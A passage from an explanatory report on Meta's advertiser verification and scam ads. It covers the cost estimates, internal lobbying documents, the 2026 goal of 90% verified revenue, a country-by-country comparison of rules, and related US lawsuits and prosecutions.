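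Local job ads may be less affected by this automatic rerouting. Group-IB's ads used each country's currency, dialect and institutions, and an ad for a Taiwanese bank is of little use in Brazil. A scammer who can no longer advertise in Taiwan would have to write a new campaign for another country. But generative tools can translate an ad and replace the bank and the currency in seconds, so they could lead more scam ads to move to other countries after one country sets a rule, even if they don't help ads pass review. This is an inference, and Meta's documents include no test of it.

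Rules for ads may also push scammers toward unpaid posts, as the Oversight Board feared in Taiwan. A fake vacancy in a job-search group can do the same harm as a paid ad, even though Meta earns nothing from it.

### The cost of verifying everyone

According to the documents, Meta could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking advertisers who stayed unverified could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Much of the lost revenue would presumably come from advertisers that Meta would be better off without, though some would come from honest businesses that dislike handing over documents.

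Meta's $2 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with other prices. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, probably far more than Meta needs. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said an identity check costs about a dollar. The estimate must include much more than the checks, perhaps staff and new systems, but Reuters gives no breakdown. Meta said it had rejected the company that quoted $20 because its process took too long, regardless of price.

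Meta's staff also worried about losing income from a paid verification program that costs businesses up to $349.99 a month. The documents describe the company's policy as "reactive only", meaning it would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. An internal playbook advised offering regulators a voluntary scheme a year before an expected law, then waiting six months before requiring checks on "new and risky" advertisers. In Hong Kong, a Meta lobbyist credited the company's negotiations with removing wording that would have forced financial advertisers to verify. Stone disputed that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet", which is consistent with Meta's own tests.

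In late 2024, Meta staff considered a voluntary commitment to verify all advertisers, partly so that the company could set its own timetable and definitions. Meta planned to announce the commitment in 2025, postponed the announcement, and then dropped it.

### Meta's target of 90%

In March 2026 Meta adopted the narrower goal of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year (*Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships*, 2026). A Meta executive told The Media Leader that the share was 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, so the plan requires a rise of 20 percentage points in 2026, compared with 15 the year before.

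With only weeks left, the published progress is hard to interpret. On November 19, 2026, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). The 90% in that headline, in English "Meta aims to verify 90% of advertisers", is also a share of advertisers, while the March commitment is for a share of revenue. Half of the advertisers could well supply 90% of the revenue if they include most of the big spenders. Yeşil may also have been talking about Turkey alone. Meta doesn't appear to have published a newer worldwide figure for revenue.

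Even if Meta reaches the target, unverified advertisers would still bring in 10% of its revenue, or over $20 billion a year at the 2025 level. That is more than the $16 billion in revenue that staff projected from all banned ads in 2024. Asked why the goal isn't 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The argument would be stronger if Meta published the share of scam ads that come from unverified advertisers.

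### Other countries and the American lawsuits

Meta has introduced narrower checks elsewhere. In June 2025 it began requiring verification for securities ads in India, and in October it expanded verification for campaigns in Thailand, according to PPC Land. Meta said it saw signs that its expansion of verification was working but gave no figures.

| Place | Main rule for platforms or advertisers | Would it cover a fake job ad? | Measured effect |
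|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Platforms must assess and reduce risks | Probably, though the Commission's example is an investment scam | None published |
| UK | Draft code with account checks, bans and reporting channels | Yes, if the ad amounts to fraud | Not yet in force |
| Taiwan | Verification of all advertisers | Yes | Up to 29% fewer scam ads in Meta's tests; 96% fewer investment scam ads according to the ministry |
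| Singapore | Verification of all advertisers | Yes | Up to 29% fewer scam ads in Meta's tests |
| India | Verification for securities ads | No | None published |
| Thailand | Expanded advertiser verification | Unclear | None published |

Turkey enforces a rule that might be a better model for job ads. In October 2026, its trade ministry fined Meta 20 million lira and TikTok 4 million lira for failing to check the identity and authorization of people who posted property and vehicle listings, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Meta ve TikTok'a milyonluk yaptırım! Mevzuata aykırı ilana ceza yağdı* (2026). A platform that confirms someone may sell a particular apartment checks the offer as well as the person. A similar rule for job ads would require platforms to confirm that an advertiser may hire for the employer it names.

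American cases have produced fewer findings about ad review. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud and profited from it. Meta strongly disputes this, and there seems to have been no ruling. The complaint cites Reuters' reporting, so it isn't independent evidence. Internal documents mention an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, into ads for financial scams on Meta's platforms, but the agency hasn't announced a result.

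Prosecutors have done more against the scammers themselves. In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Illinois announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into WhatsApp groups. They charged seven people from Taiwan and Malaysia, who were still at large that December.
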